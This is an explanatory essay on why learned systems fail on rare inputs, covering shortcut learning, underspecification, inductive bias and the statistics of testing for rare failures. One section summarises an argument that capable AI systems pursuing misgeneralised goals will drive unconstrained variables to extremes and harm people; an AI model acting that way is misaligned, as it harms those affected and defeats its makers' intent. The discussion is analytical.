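# Why learned systems fail on rare inputs that training and testing did not cover

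## Right on common inputs, wrong on rare ones

Machine learning is a way of building software from examples. To build a system that detects broken hips, engineers collect thousands of X-rays that radiologists have labelled, and an algorithm adjusts the numbers inside a model until the model's answers match the labels. The result is a rule for turning inputs into outputs that nobody wrote and that, in a large model, nobody can simply read off. Chatbots, face recognition and the perception software of self-driving cars are all built this way. Such systems often do well on common inputs but fail on an unusual one, sometimes in ways that surprise the people who built and tested them.

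### Examples, averages and held-out tests

Training examples come from particular sources, such as certain hospitals, roads or years. The training distribution is the range of inputs a source produces, together with how often it produces each. Engineers can rarely write this distribution down. They have only a sample from it, and the model may fit that sample and nothing else. The textbook chapter *Generalization*, from Dive into Deep Learning, compares this to a student who memorises the answers to past exam papers, scores perfectly on those papers and freezes at a new question. To check for this, engineers hold out some of the examples before training and score the finished model on them, which is called a held-out test. An article from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, *the emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, describes the split between training and test data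 as the "one simple trick" on which the whole field depends.

The average error on the held-out examples estimates the expected error, which is the average error the model would make over an endless stream of new inputs from the same distribution. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) gives three conditions for this estimate to be valid: the test data must be independent of the model, so that no test example has leaked into training; the examples must be independent draws from one distribution; and there must be enough of them. Leakage is hard to rule out for models trained on large parts of the internet, because the people running the test often do not know what the training data contained. Even when all three conditions hold, the score describes only the distribution that the examples came from. *Dive into Deep Learning* points out that nothing follows about any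 other distribution without a further assumption about how the two are related.

Even when test inputs come from the same distribution as the training data, the test score is an average, so it can hide large errors on rare inputs. *Statistical Learning*, a chapter of Princeton University lecture notes, gives an invented example. Researchers survey 200 residents of a town, fit a formula on 160 of them that predicts weight from height, exercise and calories, and test it on the other 40. The average squared error is 100 on both groups. A follow-up then finds that the squared error is 500 for every resident taller than seven feet. Both results can be true because so few residents are that tall. If a share *p* of inputs has error *b* and the rest have error *a*, the average is (1 − *p*)*a* + *pb*. With one resident in a thousand at 500 and everyone else at 100, the average is 100.4. A test group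 of 40 would most likely include no one that tall.

Training can also miss rare failures, because it too works by reducing an average. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) points out that large language models trained this way can still produce very bad outputs on a small subset of rare inputs, and that heavy use makes it nearly certain that some of those inputs will arrive. A system that fails on one input in a million and handles ten million a day will fail about ten times a day.

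Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, re-examined a model that caught 98.1% of hip fractures. A radiologist sorted the fractures into types, and on the 38 subtle ones the figure was 90.0%. They also looked at a model for pneumothorax, a collapsed lung with air trapped outside it. Its area under the ROC curve, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for patients who already had a chest drain, and 0.77 for patients without one. A drain is the treatment, so the model did worse on the untreated patients, whose lives were most at risk. The overall score did not reveal this because 80% of the pneumothorax images in the test set showed a drain. Although the other 20% was not a tiny share, the failure went unnoticed because nobody had labelled the two groups separately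 until a radiologist went through the model's mistakes.

Kale and Bajwa (2026), in *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision–Language Models*, found a starker gap in small open models that answer questions about chest X-rays. Two of the models detected none of 432 pneumothoraces, although one of them detected 64% of cases of another lung finding, infiltration. Their overall accuracy was only 53% and 52%, where guessing scores 50%. Readers could see from these averages that the models performed poorly, but not which diagnosis they missed completely.

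### Stars and moons

A model rewarded in training only for matching labels can use a chest drain to predict the diagnosis, because the two occur together in the data even though the drain is not part of the disease. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) showed the same kind of behavior in a very simple experiment. They made 2,000 images of a star and 2,000 of a moon, each with one shape on a canvas of 200 by 200 pixels. Stars were always in the top right or bottom left quarter, and moons were always in the top left or bottom right. They then trained a three-layer neural network, in which every unit connects to every unit of the next layer, to label each image "star" or "moon".

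The network classified all the training images correctly and did very well on new images with the same arrangement. The experimenters then made 2,000 test images in which the shapes could appear anywhere, and accuracy fell to 51.0%, about the same as guessing. The network had learned where stars and moons appear and ignored what they look like. The 51.0% fits this explanation. About half of the stars in these test images fall in the quarters where stars appeared in training, so the network labels them correctly, and it labels the rest as moons.

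At least three rules would have sorted the original images. One is based on shape, one on location, and one on the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller than the stars. More held-out images could not have distinguished between these rules, because all three fit every image from the same distribution.

Whether the network relied on location depended on its architecture. Geirhos and colleagues trained a second network on the same images, a convolutional one, which slides the same small filters across the whole picture. This network then averaged the results over all positions, which discards most of the information about location. It scored 100% on both the original and the moved images, so it was not relying on location. This does not prove that it used shape, because the test moved the objects without resizing them, and a network that counted white pixels would also have scored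 100%.

Preferring simple rules does not reliably prevent this failure either. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) considers a learner that must recognise strings made of a block of 0s followed by an equally long block of 1s. If the training set contains only two such strings, listing them can be shorter than stating the rule. A learner that picks the shortest description that fits the data may then choose the list and reject every longer string of the right form.

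The intended solution is the rule that the makers want the system to follow on all inputs, including those they never showed it. For the stars and moons, most people would expect that rule to be classification by shape. A shortcut is a rule that passes training and the held-out test but departs from the intended solution on other inputs. Geirhos and colleagues remark that which rule counts as intended is "in the eye of the beholder". Nothing in the 4,000 images marks shape as correct. Somebody who wanted to detect which corners of the canvas were occupied could use the same data, and then location would be the intended solution and shape the shortcut. For a complex task, the makers mostly cannot settle the matter by writing the intended solution down, which is why they turned to examples.

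Geirhos and colleagues sort decision rules into four nested groups. The largest contains every possible rule, including useless ones such as answering "star" whenever the image has a white pixel. The second contains the rules that classify the training images correctly. Some of these fail on new images, a fault known as overfitting. A lookup table of the 4,000 training images, for example, would classify all of them correctly but could not classify a new one. The third group contains the rules that also pass the held-out test, including both the shortcuts and the intended solution. The fourth contains only the intended solution, which still works when the test images differ systematically from the training images.

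| Rule | Training images | Held-out images | Shapes moved | Shapes resized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Star" if any pixel is white | guessing | guessing | guessing | guessing |
| Lookup table of training images | right | guessing | guessing | guessing |
| Location | right | right | guessing | right |
| Number of white pixels | right | right | right | wrong on many |
| Shape | right | right | right | right |

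The two right-hand columns separate the last three rules, and each detects only the shortcut it was designed for. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) gives a general method for building such tests for robots that follow instructions. Let *T* be the task in the instruction and *Z* a visual cue that has no bearing on it. If the two are statistically dependent in training, so that their mutual information *I*(*T*; *Z*) is above zero, a robot can act on the cue and largely ignore the instruction. The test pairs the cue from one task with the instruction for another and counts how often the robot attempts the task that matches the cue.

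Testing on a different dataset may not achieve this. In question answering, *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?* (2025) found that the datasets researchers had used to expose shortcuts differed vastly in how well they did so, and that training and test datasets largely shared the same shortcuts. Similarly, a new set of stars and moons from another artist would do little to expose a reliance on position if the stars were still in the top right.

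### Three kinds of edge case

Engineers use the term "edge case" loosely. In ordinary software it often means an extreme value, or a date such as 29 February. Makers of automated vehicles haven't settled on a meaning. ARCADE's *Proceedings Workshop Edge cases* (2021), from an EU project on automated driving, noted that two official documents defined the term differently. It also found that some practitioners try to deduce possible edge cases in advance by analysis, while others treat new ones as unforeseen by definition and monitor vehicles on the road to find them. A definition broad enough for both approaches is a rare input, or a rare combination of ordinary conditions, that the makers may not have foreseen. Koopman's *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* uses self-driving cars to illustrate three different situations that fit this definition.

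Some inputs are rare but belong to the training distribution. Pavement is occasionally slippery on a dry day, for example, because of spilled oil or sand. Koopman compares learning about such events to learning the payouts of a lottery from a million tickets. The sample will almost certainly contain no grand prize, although the grand prize is part of the distribution and, for many purposes, the most important part. More data of the same sort helps, but slowly. Driving has what he calls a heavy tail, meaning that there are so many different rare events that their combined risk is large even though the risk from each one is negligible. Language also has a long tail. *LongTail-Swap* (2025) found that language models are much less accurate on the rarest words than on the most frequent, though they still beat guessing on words that occur only once. The gap between the best and worst models was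 up to 3.8 times as wide on the rarest words, so a test on common words would have made the models look more alike than they were.

Other inputs are off-distribution, meaning that the training data contain nothing, or almost nothing, like them. An example is rain encountered by a car that trained only on sunny days. Koopman's team found that an early perception system had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, apparently because its training data included no rain or construction zones. More data from sunny days would not have fixed that problem.

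*A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases* (Schmidt, Körner and Günnemann, 2025) defines a corner case by the training data alone. An input *x* with label *y* is a corner case if its probability under the observed data is close to zero. Fog therefore stops being a corner case once a system's makers train it on fog. Whether a situation seems strange to a person does not matter under this definition. An earlier scheme listed traffic jams as an anomaly, yet some commercial driving systems operated only in them.

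Accuracy can drop steeply on rare inputs. *EsoLang-Bench* (2026) tested models on programming problems in deliberately obscure languages that are scarce in training data. The frontier models of early 2026 scored between 0 and 11.2%, though they remained highly accurate in less common mainstream languages such as Rust. Newer models have since been released, so these scores may not reflect what current models can do.

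Some inputs are new only in how they combine familiar things. Any good driving dataset contains pedestrians, poles and stop signs. A car should stop and then go when a person is resting a hand on a fixed stop sign, but it should stop and stay stopped when a construction worker is holding a stop sign on a loose pole. Collecting more data cannot cover every combination, since 20 conditions that may each be present or absent already give more than a million. *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (2026) describes the training data of vision systems as a tiny and biased subset of the possible combinations, and notes that these systems often fail when familiar concepts are combined in unusual ways. Larger models and datasets have not removed the problem. *Are Object-Centric Representations Better At Compositional Generalization?* (2026)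 reports that accuracy still drops on combinations absent from training.

The moved star is an example of this failure. The network had been trained on stars and on shapes in the top left quarter, but never on a star there. Only one of the two networks got the picture wrong, so nobody can classify an input as an edge case by looking at the input alone. Schmidt and colleagues observe that a known object in an unusual place is a corner case only for a model that depends on location, which treats it like an unknown object.

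The error alone also doesn't show what caused it. The first network's 51.0% result looked like guessing, but according to the experimenters it was consistently applying a rule about location. A system that goes wrong on a rare input may be unable to handle it, so that it breaks down or guesses, which is a capability failure. Or its training may never have settled what it should do on that input, which is called underspecification. The system may then competently pursue an aim that matched the intended one only in training, which is goal misgeneralisation.

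## Why good test scores leave other behaviour open

Shape and location both gave the right answer for every held-out image of stars and moons, so testing on those images could not distinguish a network that used shape from one that used location. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues argue in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) that this kind of ambiguity is a key reason systems with good test scores behave badly in use.

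### Many predictors, one score

Their definition starts from the pipeline, which is the full procedure that trains a model and validates it. Let *P* be the training distribution, and let *f* be a predictor, meaning a trained model seen as a rule from inputs to outputs. The risk *R*(*f*) is the expected error of *f* on inputs from *P*, and the held-out score estimates it. Now take all the predictors that the architecture can express and keep those with a risk within some small margin ε of the lowest possible:

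*G* = { *f* : *R*(*f*) ≤ *R*min + ε }

The pipeline is underspecified if it could return many different members of *G*. The 2020 definition referred to equally strong "held-out performance in the training domain". The 2022 journal version changed this phrase to "test performance", which makes underspecification relative to the tests the pipeline applies. A stress test with resized shapes would remove the pixel-counting networks from *G*, but the remaining networks could still differ in other behaviour.

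A large *G* does harm only if its members disagree on inputs the system will meet in use. Two networks can have quite different weights and still give the same answers. But the score puts almost no limit on how much members of *G* can differ on inputs that *P* rarely or never produces. If a type of input appears once in 10,000 examples, a model that always fails on it loses only 0.01 percentage points of accuracy. On a test of 10,000 examples with accuracy around 95%, chance alone moves the score by about 0.2 points.

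*How Underspecification Presents Challenges for Machine Learning* (D'Amour and Heller, 2021) describes the problem as a gap between the requirements people have in mind when they build a model and the requirements the pipeline enforces.

### Two epidemics with the same beginning

The clearest example in the 2020 paper has only two adjustable numbers. In a standard model of an epidemic, people move from susceptible to infected to recovered. Let *s* and *i* be the shares of the population that are susceptible and infected. An infected person passes the disease to β others per day while everyone else is still susceptible, and stays infectious for *D* days on average. The infected share then changes at the rate

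d*i*/d*t* = β*si* − *i*/*D*

Early on, nearly everyone is susceptible, so *s* is close to 1 and infections grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/*D*. Early case counts are therefore enough to estimate this difference, but they give almost no information about β or *D* separately, because any pair with the same difference fits them equally well.

The table compares two such pairs. The figures are an illustration and do not come from the paper.

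| | Short infection | Long infection |
|---|---|---|
| β (per day) | 0.25 | 0.143 |
| *D* (days) | 7 | 28 |
| Early growth rate (per day) | 0.107 | 0.107 |
| Infected per million on day 30, starting from 10 | about 250 | about 250 |
| Share of population infected at the peak | 10.9% | 40.3% |

The peak comes when β*s* has fallen to 1/*D*, so *s* = 1/(β*D*). The quantity *i* + *s* − ln(*s*)/(β*D*) stays constant throughout the epidemic and starts at about 1, so the peak share is 1 − (1 + ln β*D*)/(β*D*). This share depends on β*D*, which is 1.75 for the short infection and 4 for the long one.

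D'Amour and colleagues fitted the same equations that they had used to generate their data, so the form of the model was exactly right, but the forecasts still diverged. The forecast depended on incidental choices, such as the value of *D* from which the fitting started. Later data would show which forecast was right, but slowly. By the time 1% of people are infected, daily growth has dropped to about 0.101 for the short infection and 0.105 for the long one, a difference that noisy case counts could easily hide. A clinical study of how long patients stay infectious would show which forecast was right much sooner, but its results would come from outside the training data.

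### Weak directions

Neural networks have far more than two adjustable numbers. D'Amour and colleagues analysed a simplified network called a random-feature model, which computes *f*(*x*) = τ · σ(*Wx*). *W* is a fixed matrix of random numbers, σ is a simple nonlinear function, and training adjusts only the weights τ until the model fits the training data. Drawing a new *W* gives a new model.

When the inputs, examples and random features are all numerous, almost every draw of *W* yields nearly the same risk on the training distribution, so test scores give no reason to prefer one draw to another. But for any particular draw there is a shift, a fixed amount added to every test input, that substantially raises that model's error and does much less harm to a model with an independently drawn *W*. Each model therefore has its own weak direction, which its test score does not reveal. The shift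 in the proof is chosen using knowledge of *W*, so the result establishes that weak directions exist and differ between models, but not how often ordinary inputs shift in those directions.

### When the best-scoring rule is wrong

In the stars and moons example, training could have found the intended solution, because classifying by shape also scores 100%. In other cases, the intended solution scores lower than an unintended one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that some collapsed lungs are so faint on an X-ray that a model using only the lung gets 90% of cases right, while a model that also uses the presence of a chest drain gets 94%. Training for accuracy will then favour the model that uses drains, and a better training algorithm will only find that model more reliably. This situation is common.

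D'Amour and colleagues distinguish this structural kind of failure, in which the rule with the lowest risk on *P* is itself wrong, from failures due to underspecification, in which *G* contains a right rule but the pipeline may return another member of *G*. To fix a structural failure, the makers must change the data or the objective, and they may have to accept 90% on the old test where they used to get 94%. They can in principle fix an underspecified pipeline without lowering its score, because some member of *G* already meets the extra requirement. But they have to think of that requirement before they can state it and select for it.

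One way to look for underspecification is to run the same training pipeline several times with different random seeds and see whether the resulting models disagree. Disagreement shows that the pipeline left the behaviour open. If the models all make the same mistake, the failure may be structural, or the training method may favour the same wrong behaviour in every run.

### What breaks the tie

Which member of *G* training produces depends largely on inductive bias. Engineers build in some biases deliberately. The convolutional network, for example, averaged over positions and so discarded location. Other biases are unintended by-products of the training algorithm. A model that predicts *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ might be trained on a single example in which both inputs are 1 and the answer is 2. The weights (1, 1), (2, 0) and (0, 2) all fit. Gradient descent, the usual training method, adjusts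 weights in small steps that reduce the error. If both weights start at zero, it always changes them by equal amounts, so it stops at (1, 1). On a new input with *x*₁ = 1 and *x*₂ = 0, the model then predicts 1, whereas the other two solutions would have predicted 2 and 0.

*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) reviews attempts to extend this observation to deep networks. For linear models with at least as many features as examples, the method provably finds the smallest weights that fit the data. Many researchers think that deep networks are similarly biased toward smooth or simple functions. *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) goes further and argues that keeping a network's weights small already very strongly favours functions that a short program can compute.

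On the training distribution, such a preference is a real safeguard. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* restates a standard guarantee. If a rule takes *L* bits to describe and fits all *n* training examples, then with probability at least 1 − δ its error on new inputs from the same distribution is at most

(*L* ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / *n*

With 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, a 100-bit rule that fits them all has an error of at most 0.72%. A 50-bit shortcut that fits the same examples has a stronger guarantee, at most 0.38%. Both guarantees are correct, but they cover only inputs drawn from *P*, the distribution that the examples came from.

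The same work defines a shortcut as a rule that fits the training data and is shorter than the intended one, so a learner that always picks the shortest fitting rule will miss the intended one whenever a shortcut exists. The list of two strings in the previous section was one example. Another uses graphs, which are networks of points and lines. In the positive training examples, two marked points sit exactly opposite each other on a ring. In the negative ones, they sit on separate rings. Under the intended rule, an example is positive if the points share a ring and lie half its length apart. Under a shorter rule, it is positive if any path connects them. The shorter rule fits every training example but gives the wrong answer when the marked points are neighbours on a ring.

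To test whether trained networks rely on an easy cue, experimenters taught small language models to evaluate arithmetic expressions by writing out every step, and planted a signal in the steps that always agreed with the answer. In one version, the signal was a value returned deep inside the calculation. The model scored 100% on new expressions of the same kind. When the experimenters broke the link between signal and answer, accuracy fell to 7.0%, and the model followed the signal 92.7% of the time. Across six versions of the experiment, it followed the signal in 70% to 99% of cases. A model that was given only the current subproblem, without the signal, still got at least 86% of its answers right. These were six-layer networks trained from scratch, and the signals were planted deliberately, so the experiment shows what a network does when an easy cue is available but does not measure how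 often real data contain one.

The amount of training data also matters, and more is not always safer. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) treats learning as compression. A rule takes *L* bits to describe, and its imperfect predictions add *d* bits per example, so the total for *N* examples is *L* + *Nd*. The learner picks the rule with the lowest total, so a larger *N* favours rules with a lower *d*, even if they take more bits to describe.

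| Rule | *L* (bits) | *d* (bits per example) | Cheapest when *N* is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple shortcut | 100 | 0.3 | below 4,500 |
| Intended rule | 1,000 | 0.1 | 4,500 to 90,000 |
| Rule that exploits every cue in the data | 10,000 | 0 | above 90,000 |

Marty and colleagues tested the theory on images of handwritten digits, training networks to tell small digits from large ones. The digit's colour was an easy but unreliable cue. A strip of pixels at the edge of the image was highly predictive in training, but a network could use it only by memorising many separate patterns. As the training set grew, networks moved from colour to the digit's shape in one set-up, and from shape to the edge patterns in the other. The dataset sizes at which they switched correlated at 0.976 with the sizes the theory predicted, although the networks shifted gradually where the theory has a sudden jump. The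 move to the edge patterns is a structural failure in the sense above, because the rule that uses them scores best on the training distribution. Real tasks have cues that overlap and are only partly reliable, which the theory does not yet handle.

Chance determines whatever behaviour inductive bias leaves open. D'Amour and Heller list the random seed, the order of the examples and even the hardware among the factors that can determine which model training produces.

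### Simple in which language?

There is no neutral way to measure the length of a rule. Sterkenburg and colleagues point out that changing the encoding can make a short rule long or a long one short. They also know of no theorem that ties the simplicity of an individual model to good performance on new data, and the theorems they do find concern whole classes of models. Although the guarantee quoted above looks like an exception, it also depends on fixing a description language before seeing the data, and it is useful only if the true rule happens to be short in that language.

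David Hume raised this difficulty in the eighteenth century when he asked what justifies any inference from observed cases to unobserved ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Induction* sets out his argument that a strict proof yields the wrong kind of conclusion and an appeal to experience is circular. Nelson Goodman added a further puzzle in 1955. A thing is "grue" if it is green and examined before some future date, or if it is blue and not examined before then. Every emerald examined so far supports "all emeralds are grue" exactly as well as "all emeralds are green", yet the two claims disagree about emeralds first examined after that date. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) gives Goodman's answer to the objection that "green" is simpler, which is that simplicity depends on the language, and in a language with "grue" as a basic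 word, "green" needs the complicated definition.

*Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) suggests that people find some properties natural because noticing them was useful to their ancestors. A network trained from scratch has no evolutionary history to give it the same sense of what is natural.

The no-free-lunch theorems are machine learning's version of the puzzle. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) illustrates them with a person who predicts on three mornings whether the oatmeal will be tasty, knowing only how it was on the mornings before. There are eight possible sequences of tasty and not tasty. Any prediction method makes no mistakes on one sequence, one mistake on three sequences, two mistakes on another three, and three mistakes on the last. Averaged over all eight sequences, every method is wrong half the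 time, including one that always predicts the opposite of what past mornings suggest.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald accept that no method working from data alone succeeds everywhere, so each must favour some rules over others. *Solomonoff induction* (2026) makes the same point about deep networks. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reject the stronger conclusion, drawn by some, that all learning algorithms are equally good, because giving every sequence the same weight amounts to assuming that nothing can be learned from the past.

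### Does pretraining supply the right bias?

If some bias is unavoidable, large models may have a good one. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) argues that the problems people care about share a great deal of structure, and that neural networks are well matched to it. Pretraining, in which a model learns from a huge and varied collection of data before being adapted to a task, should improve the match. Marty and colleagues' theory explains this by saying that a pretrained model has already learned much of what it needs to express the intended rule, so the rule takes fewer additional bits to encode. If pretraining reduced the number of bits for the intended rule in the table from 1,000 to 300, the learner would abandon the shortcut after 1,000 examples instead of 4,500. But pretraining can also reduce the number of bits needed to encode unreliable cues, in which case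 the learner would start to exploit them sooner.

Pretraining changes which rules a model favours, but there is weaker evidence that it determines which ones the model learns. In 2021, D'Amour and Heller tested an image model pretrained on 300 million pictures and found that its results on corrupted images still varied with the random seed of its final training stage. Models have changed a great deal since then.

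In *ABD* (2026), a newer test, language models look at several small logical worlds and write a rule that picks out the exceptions to a general principle. Each rule is then tried on fresh worlds from the same generator. Of the rules by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 that worked on every world in the prompt, only 28.5% also worked on the fresh ones. The two sets of worlds have slightly different distributions because the ones in the prompt were deliberately made harder, but that should have made the fresh worlds easier if anything, so it does not explain the drop. Newer models may do better, and the rules a model writes on request need not resemble the rules that training builds into its weights. Still, when this large pretrained model found a rule that fitted every world it had seen, the rule usually failed on new ones.

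The most capable models' behaviour on a rare input depends on biases from pretraining. A good score on common inputs reveals as little about those biases as it did about the star network's reliance on location.

### Would a more capable system meet more rare inputs?

So far, the rarer an input is, the less a failure on it has mattered. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who think superhuman AI would probably kill everyone, argue that this will not last. *If current AIs are mostly weird in extreme cases, what's the problem?*, an online supplement to their book, makes the case in three steps.

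On one view, strange behaviour in extreme cases is evidence that a system's actual aims differ from the intended ones, and a more capable system will be in extreme cases more often because it has more options. Our distant ancestors could not make ice cream, and almost everything that people in rich countries eat today would have been extreme by their standards. A superintelligent system could invent options that no human or AI has ever had, so it would constantly be in situations unlike its training. Tree Gridworld, a simulated environment, is a small example. As an agent there gets better at felling trees, it causes a shortage that it never trained on.

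Finally, the best solution to a problem tends to lie at an extreme. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, quoted in the supplement, warns that a system optimising a function of only some variables "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". Suppose a program divides a machine's ten hours between production and maintenance, and its score counts only production. If it can choose only among schedules like last year's, with one to three hours of maintenance, it will choose one hour, but if it can choose any schedule, it will choose none. When the score and the limits are all linear and a best solution exists, a theorem guarantees that a best solution lies at a corner of the permitted region. According to the supplement, something similar probably holds in practice for many other problems.

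If the argument is right, a held-out score becomes less informative as a system improves, because the score weights each kind of input by how common it was in training. If half the residents of the invented town from the previous section were taller than seven feet, the same formula's average error would rise from 100.4 to 300.

The first step of the argument is the weakest, because strange behaviour on an odd input may be a capability failure, which greater capability would tend to fix. The argument depends on cases of goal misgeneralisation, and a strange output alone is not enough to identify one.

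The second step also conflates situations that are new as a whole with situations whose parts are new. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* does not discuss the argument, but it includes a relevant result. If a model answered a subproblem correctly in training, and its answer depends only on that subproblem, it will also answer that subproblem correctly within any larger problem, even an unfamiliar one. In the experiments, models restricted in this way got 92.4% right when the written calculations were three to five times as long as the longest in training, while unrestricted models got 10.1%. So a capable system could constantly meet new situations and handle them well if it built its responses from familiar pieces. But the guarantee does not cover new subproblems, which are what Yudkowsky and Soares have in mind when they speak of radically new options.

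Training on a wider range of situations also helps, as it does with fog, and more capable systems have usually had such training, but nobody can collect examples of an option that does not exist yet.

The step about extremes depends on the system optimizing hard for an objective that leaves out something people care about. The system's makers can limit this optimization with rules. For example, a rule that maintenance must take at least one hour would protect the machine however capable the scheduler became. But they can write that rule only if someone has noticed that the score leaves out maintenance.

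## How much testing it takes to rule out a rare failure

The makers of the scheduling program could notice the missing maintenance after a few runs, because the fault shows in every schedule. A fault that affects one input in a million is much harder to notice, because the number of tests needed to find a fault or rule it out grows in proportion to its rarity.

### The rule of three

Suppose that a system fails on a share *p* of the inputs it meets in use, and that testers draw *n* inputs at random from that use. Each input passes with probability 1 − *p*, so all of them pass with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If the testers see no failure, they can rule out every value of *p* that would have made a clean run less than 5% likely. The largest value they cannot rule out satisfies

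(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons with more than 30 cases who report never having had a particular complication. A surgeon who has done 60 operations without cutting a bile duct has ruled out only rates above about 5%.

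The table applies the rule to a system that handles a million requests a day.

| Clean tests | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures a day at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 300 |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 30 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% (one in a million) | 1 |

The true rate may be far below the bound, but the tests are little evidence of that. A system that fails on one in 1,000 inputs has a 37% chance of passing all 1,000 tests. If a company tests twenty systems whose failure rates equal the bound, on average one of them will pass.

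Cook calculates in *First time seeing a rare event* that after one failure in *N* tests, the failure rate plausibly lies between about 0.1/*N* and 4.7/*N*. The upper limit is only about 50% higher than after *N* tests with no failures, but the testers now know that the failure happens.

AI companies use the same arithmetic. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) had OpenAI models write new replies in about 100,000 old conversations. They noted that a failure with a true rate of 0.003% had a 95% chance of appearing at least once. To estimate the rates of much rarer failures, testers have to forecast them by extrapolating from the tests they ran.

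The rule also assumes the tests are independent. Suppose 1,000 test prompts are rewordings of ten questions, and the system always treats the rewordings of a question alike. The testers then have only ten independent tests, and the exact formula gives an upper bound of 26% instead of 0.3%.

### A billion hours

Engineers faced this limit long before they were concerned about neural networks. The requirement for critical systems on civil aircraft is commonly less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that this is reasonable, because even at that rate a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

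*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by Butler and Finelli, calculates how long it would take to check such a figure. Its example is a program with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission, which means a mean time to failure of about ten billion hours. Testers running one copy would wait 1.14 million years, on average, to see it fail, and testers running 10,000 copies at once would wait 114 years. By the rule of three, they would need to run the program about three times as long without a failure to rule out a higher failure rate with 95% confidence.

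Butler and Finelli found that testing is feasible in one case, when a system receives inputs rarely and testers can run it quickly. If a program gets one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the testing time falls from 1.14 million years to 1.32 years. A flight controller gets ten or more inputs a second, so testers cannot save time this way.

Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar limit by asking what a clean record should make somebody believe. Suppose that an observer starts by giving equal weight to every possible failure rate λ. After *t*₀ hours without a failure, the weight on each rate is proportional to e^(−λ*t*₀), the chance that a system with that rate would have survived so long. Averaging over all the rates, the chance that the system survives another *t* hours is

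*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*)

When *t* equals *t*₀, the probability is one half. A thousand hours of testing without a failure therefore justify even odds on another thousand, and even odds on a billion hours require a billion hours of testing without a failure. An observer with strong prior confidence could accept less testing, but most of the assurance would then come from the prior. Littlewood and Strigini give the example of someone who wants even odds on a million hours and is willing to test for a thousand. That person has to start out more or less believing in the million-hour figure.

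Finding and repairing faults during testing helps less and less as testing goes on. In tests of one command and control system, the estimated mean time to the next failure was about 1/22 of the time already spent on testing after 40 failures, and about 1/70 after 130. Frequent faults show up early, so testers remove them first, leaving many faults that each appear very seldom. Data from some large systems suggested that about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running.

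A repair can also introduce a new fault. Littlewood and Strigini argue that the only way to gain confidence in a repair is to run the repaired program for a long time without a failure caused by the change. Retraining a neural network to fix one failure changes many weights at once, so testers have even less reason to count the old version's failure-free tests as evidence about the new one.

Engineers who cannot test one system for long enough might combine two, but the failures of the two are seldom independent, because some inputs are harder than others. If one system fails on an input, the input is probably difficult, so the other is more likely to fail on it too. If failures were independent, two systems that each fail on one input in 1,000 would both fail on only one in a million, and 3,000 clean tests of each could replace three million tests of the pair. Experiments with separately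 written programs found some gain in reliability, but much less than independence would give.

Testers also cannot save time by overloading the system, as they would with a bridge. A bridge that holds twice the expected traffic will hold the expected traffic, because its response to load is continuous. Software mostly fails on specific combinations of events, so passing a test that seems harder does not guarantee passing one that seems easier.

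Littlewood and Strigini (2011) returned to the subject about twenty years later in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* and found that their basic message still held. Faster computers had made it feasible to simulate far more testing, but it was now uncertain whether the simulation was faithful and whether the program that checked the answers could be trusted. The second doubt matters a great deal for chatbots, where running three million prompts is feasible but another model usually has to grade the replies. If the grader misses half of the failures at random, the bound on the failure rate after *n* apparently clean tests is 6/*n* instead of 3/*n*. If it misses every failure of some kind, the tests give no bound on how often that kind occurs.

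### Miles without a death

Driving is a less extreme case, because human drivers fail far more often than the aviation requirement allows. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* reports that researchers at RAND, an American research organisation, used a human benchmark of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, a self-driving car would have to cover about 275 million miles without a death to show that its rate is no worse. Kalra (2016), in *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?*, estimated that this would take more than 12 years with 100 cars driving day and night, or six weeks with 10,000 cars.

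It takes many more miles to show that a car is somewhat better than a person. If the car's true death rate is 20% below the human rate, testing has to continue until there have been enough deaths to tell the two rates apart. A rough calculation gives about five billion miles, over which human drivers would cause about 54 deaths and the car about 43. Kalra and Paddock's *Driving to Safety* puts the requirement at hundreds of millions to hundreds of billions of miles, depending on what the test has to show, and concludes that test-driving alone could not establish the cars' safety before they went on sale.

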